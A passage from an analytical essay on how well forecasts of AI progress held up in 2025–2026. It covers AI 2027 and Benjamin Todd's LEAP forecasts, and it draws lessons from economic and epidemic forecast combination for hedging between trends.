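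The accuracy of the individual forecasts varied widely. The story predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In METR's data, progress in the length of coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as on the curve the forecasters intended, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they published, which contained an error.

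The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concern compute, which it considers less central than what AI systems can do. That choice is reasonable, but critics and supporters of the forecast could each cite the figure that favors their view.

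In July 2026 the project raised its estimate to about 0.75, and the latest range is 0.7 to 0.9. The latest grading leaves out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise.

In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027. At 0.65 times the story's pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This projection assumes a constant pace, so it wouldn't hold if the trend broke. In February 2026, AI's help with AI research was one of the areas furthest behind the story. By November, it was five months ahead, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right.

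### Halfway between two trends

Todd (2026) gives the clearest account of a hedge that failed, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He says nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to its older rate. He often set his forecasts halfway between the two, but progress followed the faster trend.

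The table compares his LEAP forecasts, and those of others on the panel, with the results up to October 2026.

| Quantity and date | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd's, for most | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
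| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Interval included the result | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also forecast $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. By his count, three of the five outcomes he formally forecast fell inside his intervals, and his forecasts for the other two were much too low.

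Two misses out of five are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. If the intervals were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 26% chance of missing at least two of five. For 90% intervals, the chance is 8%. Both misses were also on hard problems with checkable answers, so one surprise about reasoning models can explain both. They are still serious because they were large, with FrontierMath scores passing his forecast for the end of 2026 within about four months.

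Other forecasters on the panel were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast that AI systems would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026. AI systems had already scored 33% on one set of these problems when the Institute published the forecast.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Todd does not report log scores for the groups, so the ranking is based on central forecasts for a few quantities that tend to rise together.

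An earlier tournament supports part of the ranking. In 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate overall. Their accuracy differed on AI, where, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

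Weighting people by their general record would not have corrected for how much worse these superforecasters did on AI, because their general record was as good as the experts'. The superforecasters are therefore a poorer substitute for people with a record in AI than their success in geopolitics suggests.

Forecasters also sometimes expect too much progress. Both groups in the tournament expected more progress in climate technology than happened. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a set of 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Among the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, the forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for compute and for the number of research papers.

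Even before the trend broke, Metaculus's AI forecasts were informative on average, but much less so than its forecasts on other subjects. The AI questions had an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, on a scale where an uninformed forecast scores zero. Prieto found that about 70% of the AI forecasts beat the uninformed one.

### Wrong weights, wrong components or a missing scenario

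After a miss, a forecaster can find the cause by changing one part of the mixture at a time. If different weights on the same components would have scored well, the weights were wrong. If no set of weights would have scored well, but widening or moving the components would have fixed the score, the components were wrong. If neither change would have worked, the list lacked a scenario. In the worked example, if the ECI had come in at 190, the forecast would have scored −11 even with all the weight on the doubled-rate component. Increasing that component's standard deviation from 3 to 6 would have raised the score to −5, so its width would have mattered more than its weight.

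Todd's time horizon forecast passes the first test. It was 6 hours, twice as high as most others', and in October it looked on track. It didn't require a new scenario, because most panelists could have reached it by giving more weight to a trend they already knew.

His FrontierMath forecast does not. If 32% was the midpoint between two trends, the faster trend can't have pointed to more than 64%, even if the slower one pointed to 0%. But the slower trend should have pointed to at least 24%, which o3 had already reached, because a record can't fall. That limits the faster trend to 40%, so even with all his weight on it, he would have forecast at most 40%, far below 94%.

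So the component was wrong, probably because, as Todd says, he hadn't fully appreciated that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath's best score was 2% just before o3 and 40.7% a year later. By a rough calculation, a straight line through these two scores reaches about 68% by September 2026, while a straight line through their log odds reaches about 90%. But starting the log-odds line from o3's 24% instead of the 2% gives only about 55%. Using log odds would have helped, and the rest of the miss is either scatter or faster progress than the trend since 2024.

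Summaries of expert panels can easily understate uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, among LEAP's 339 experts, each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people contribute about equally to the total variation in the forecasts. Someone who takes the median forecast and puts a typical expert's interval around it therefore leaves out about half of the variance. If the distributions are roughly normal, such a "90%" interval contains only about 75% of the panel's combined probability.

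Mathematics research is the closest example of a missing scenario. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it formally.

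Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Anyone who shared that assumption could have forecast FrontierMath scores perfectly and still been surprised by the research results. The biological anchors had a similar weakness because they all relied on the same assumptions about compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges their headline date to be about twenty years too late.

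The AI Futures Model is harder to classify. It assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report. The speed-up was on the list of scenarios in the sense that some simulated paths contained it, but the model may have lacked the mechanism that caused it.

### What economists learned from shifting economies

AI forecasters have seen perhaps two breaks in trend, while economists have seen many more and have decades of forecasts that span them. In *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*, James Stock and Mark Watson (2004) used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country, such as interest rates and share prices. They made a forecast from each predictor, combined the forecasts in various ways, and compared both the individual and combined forecasts with a simple model that predicts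 growth from past growth.

Individual predictors that worked well in one decade or country often failed in another, and on average they did worse than the simple model. Combinations of the same forecasts often did better than the simple model. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, reacted least to recent performance. This is the forecast combination puzzle again, but in data full of shifts, where quick reactions might have been expected to help.

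In *Pooling of forecasts* (2004), David Hendry and Michael Clements explain why pooling can help when models are each wrong in their own way and the series undergoes location shifts (sudden changes in its average level). After a shift, a model that predicts a return to the old average keeps making the same error, while a model that adapts at once also wrongly adjusts to every random fluctuation.

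Suppose a series scatters around its average with a variance of 1, and then the average shifts. Model A keeps forecasting the old average, while model B forecasts the most recent value. The table gives each model's average squared error after the shift, with the size of the shift measured in standard deviations of the scatter.

| Size of the shift | Model A | Model B | Mean of both forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
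| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |

The pooled forecast is never the worst of the three, and it beats both model A and model B for shifts between about 0.6 and 1.7. It does so because averaging halves A's bias and reduces B's noise.

Averaging AI forecasts did little to cancel their errors in 2025 and 2026, because superforecasters, experts and the public all underestimated benchmark results. Only including sources with a different bias could have improved the average. Company leaders were one such source, but they have an obvious interest in high expectations, so a forecaster in early 2025 had good reason to discount what they said.

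Another result from economics bears on Todd's halfway rule. In *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann (2007) showed that forecasters can sometimes do best by keeping some data from before a break, even when they know the break happened. The old data bias the estimate but also make it less noisy, and soon after a break the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

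Suppose m quarters have passed since a break, and the forecaster also uses n quarters from before it. If the average gain per quarter changed by d, and single quarters scatter around the average with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the estimated gain is

d² n² / (m + n)² + s² / (m + n)

The fraction with d² is the bias, and the fraction with s² is the noise. The table shows the typical error of the estimated yearly rate for the ECI, with a rise from 8 to 15 points a year and, for illustration, a scatter of 3 points per quarter.

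| Time since the break | New data only | One year of old data added | Two years of old data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.5 points | 6.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 1 year | 6.0 points | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 2 years | 4.2 points | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |

For about a year after April 2024, a forecaster did better on average by giving the old trend some weight. By early 2026 the old data no longer helped. Todd's caution was defensible when he adopted it, but less so by the time he joined LEAP in August 2025. He had dropped it by the end of that year.

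The example assumes a known date for the break. When its date and size are unknown, Pesaran and Timmermann propose making a forecast from each of several windows of past data and averaging the forecasts, with or without weights based on past accuracy. METR's three doubling times come from windows of this kind. Most of the economic evidence concerns the squared error of single-number forecasts, but a forecaster who needs a full distribution should still mix the distributions from the different windows.

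### What epidemic forecasters learned

Epidemic forecasts are closer to AI forecasts, because they give full probability distributions for quantities that can grow exponentially and then change course. They also resolve every week, so epidemic forecasters have a fuller record of their accuracy than AI forecasters do.

Trained weights have worked for influenza. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*, Nicholas Reich and colleagues (2019) combined 21 models by stacking, with weights fitted to past flu seasons. In the severe 2017/2018 season, their mixture did better on average than each of its components. It also beat the simple average of all the models submitted to a forecasting challenge run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and came second overall.

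In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Evan Ray and colleagues (2023) tested equal and trained weights for combining the forecasts that dozens of teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The teams' relative accuracy kept changing, and occasionally a forecast was far out of line with the reported data. The researchers recommend the equally weighted median of all forecasts as the safer choice under these conditions. Trained weights could still help where some teams had a stable record of doing well.

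Flu seasons differ in size and timing but follow a similar pattern, so last year's best model tends to do well again. In a new pandemic, the conditions that made a model successful could vanish within months. AI progress resembles a pandemic in this respect, and there are far fewer resolved AI forecasts from which to learn weights.

Equal weighting needs a minimum standard for which sources to include. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on questions from Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a difference well within chance. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below them. Most questions in such contests have nothing to do with AI progress, but adding many weak sources can make an average worse on any topic.

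Combining forecasts also did not solve the main problem here, which is predicting changes in trend. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Velma Lopez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Combined forecasts outperformed the other approaches overall, but in the growth phases of the big waves, including Delta and Omicron, fewer than half of actual case counts fell inside the 95% intervals. An average of forecasts won't include a turn that none of them includes. A median is worse, because it ignores the few teams that do predict the turn.

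The hub teams all forecast the same quantity using different methods, so what they learned applies to combining opinions about how much weight to give a scenario, but not to combining the scenarios themselves.

### Was the hedge a mistake?

In 2025 and 2026, everyone who hedged towards slower progress made less accurate forecasts of benchmarks and revenue as a result, but that outcome alone doesn't show that forecasters should stop hedging. If progress had returned to its rate before April 2024, Todd's halfway forecasts would have been about as much too high as they were in fact too low, and reviewers in autumn 2026 would have criticised people for expecting fast progress to last.

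Todd made the narrower mistake of choosing a value between two scenarios that neither of them predicted. If he had mixed the two trends' distributions with half the weight on each, his log score would have been at most 0.69 worse than the faster trend's. A forecast concentrated at the midpoint has no such limit, and once the trends have diverged far enough, it does badly whichever one holds.

The record is also small. Every benchmark in the table of LEAP forecasts depends on the same models, so a dozen misses can come from one surprise. The misses reflect only two changes of pace, both accelerations, and the second is well documented only at Anthropic. If we add half an imaginary break in each direction, as in the calculation from precedent, one acceleration gives odds of 3 to 1 that the next break is upward. Two accelerations give odds of 5 to 1, which still leaves a one in six chance that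 the next break is a slowdown. If the second change was only Anthropic catching up with OpenAI's change of 2024, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Not everyone accepts that the forecasts were too low. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI systems do inside those companies. He finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the ones AI systems can complete are far shorter. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This covers only four months at one company, and staff may hand over different tasks as the systems improve. But if Naam is right, forecasts of practical usefulness that extended the time-horizon trend were too high in the same months that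 most benchmark forecasts were too low.

No forecast in this record has faced a stall, so including components for slower progress has only lowered scores, as including one for faster progress did before 2024. With 5% on the stall and 95% on the present rate, the worked example's mixture would score only 0.05 lower than the plain trend if the present rate held, and 2.1 higher if a stall came. The mixture would match the plain trend's average score if about one nine-month period in forty brought a stall.
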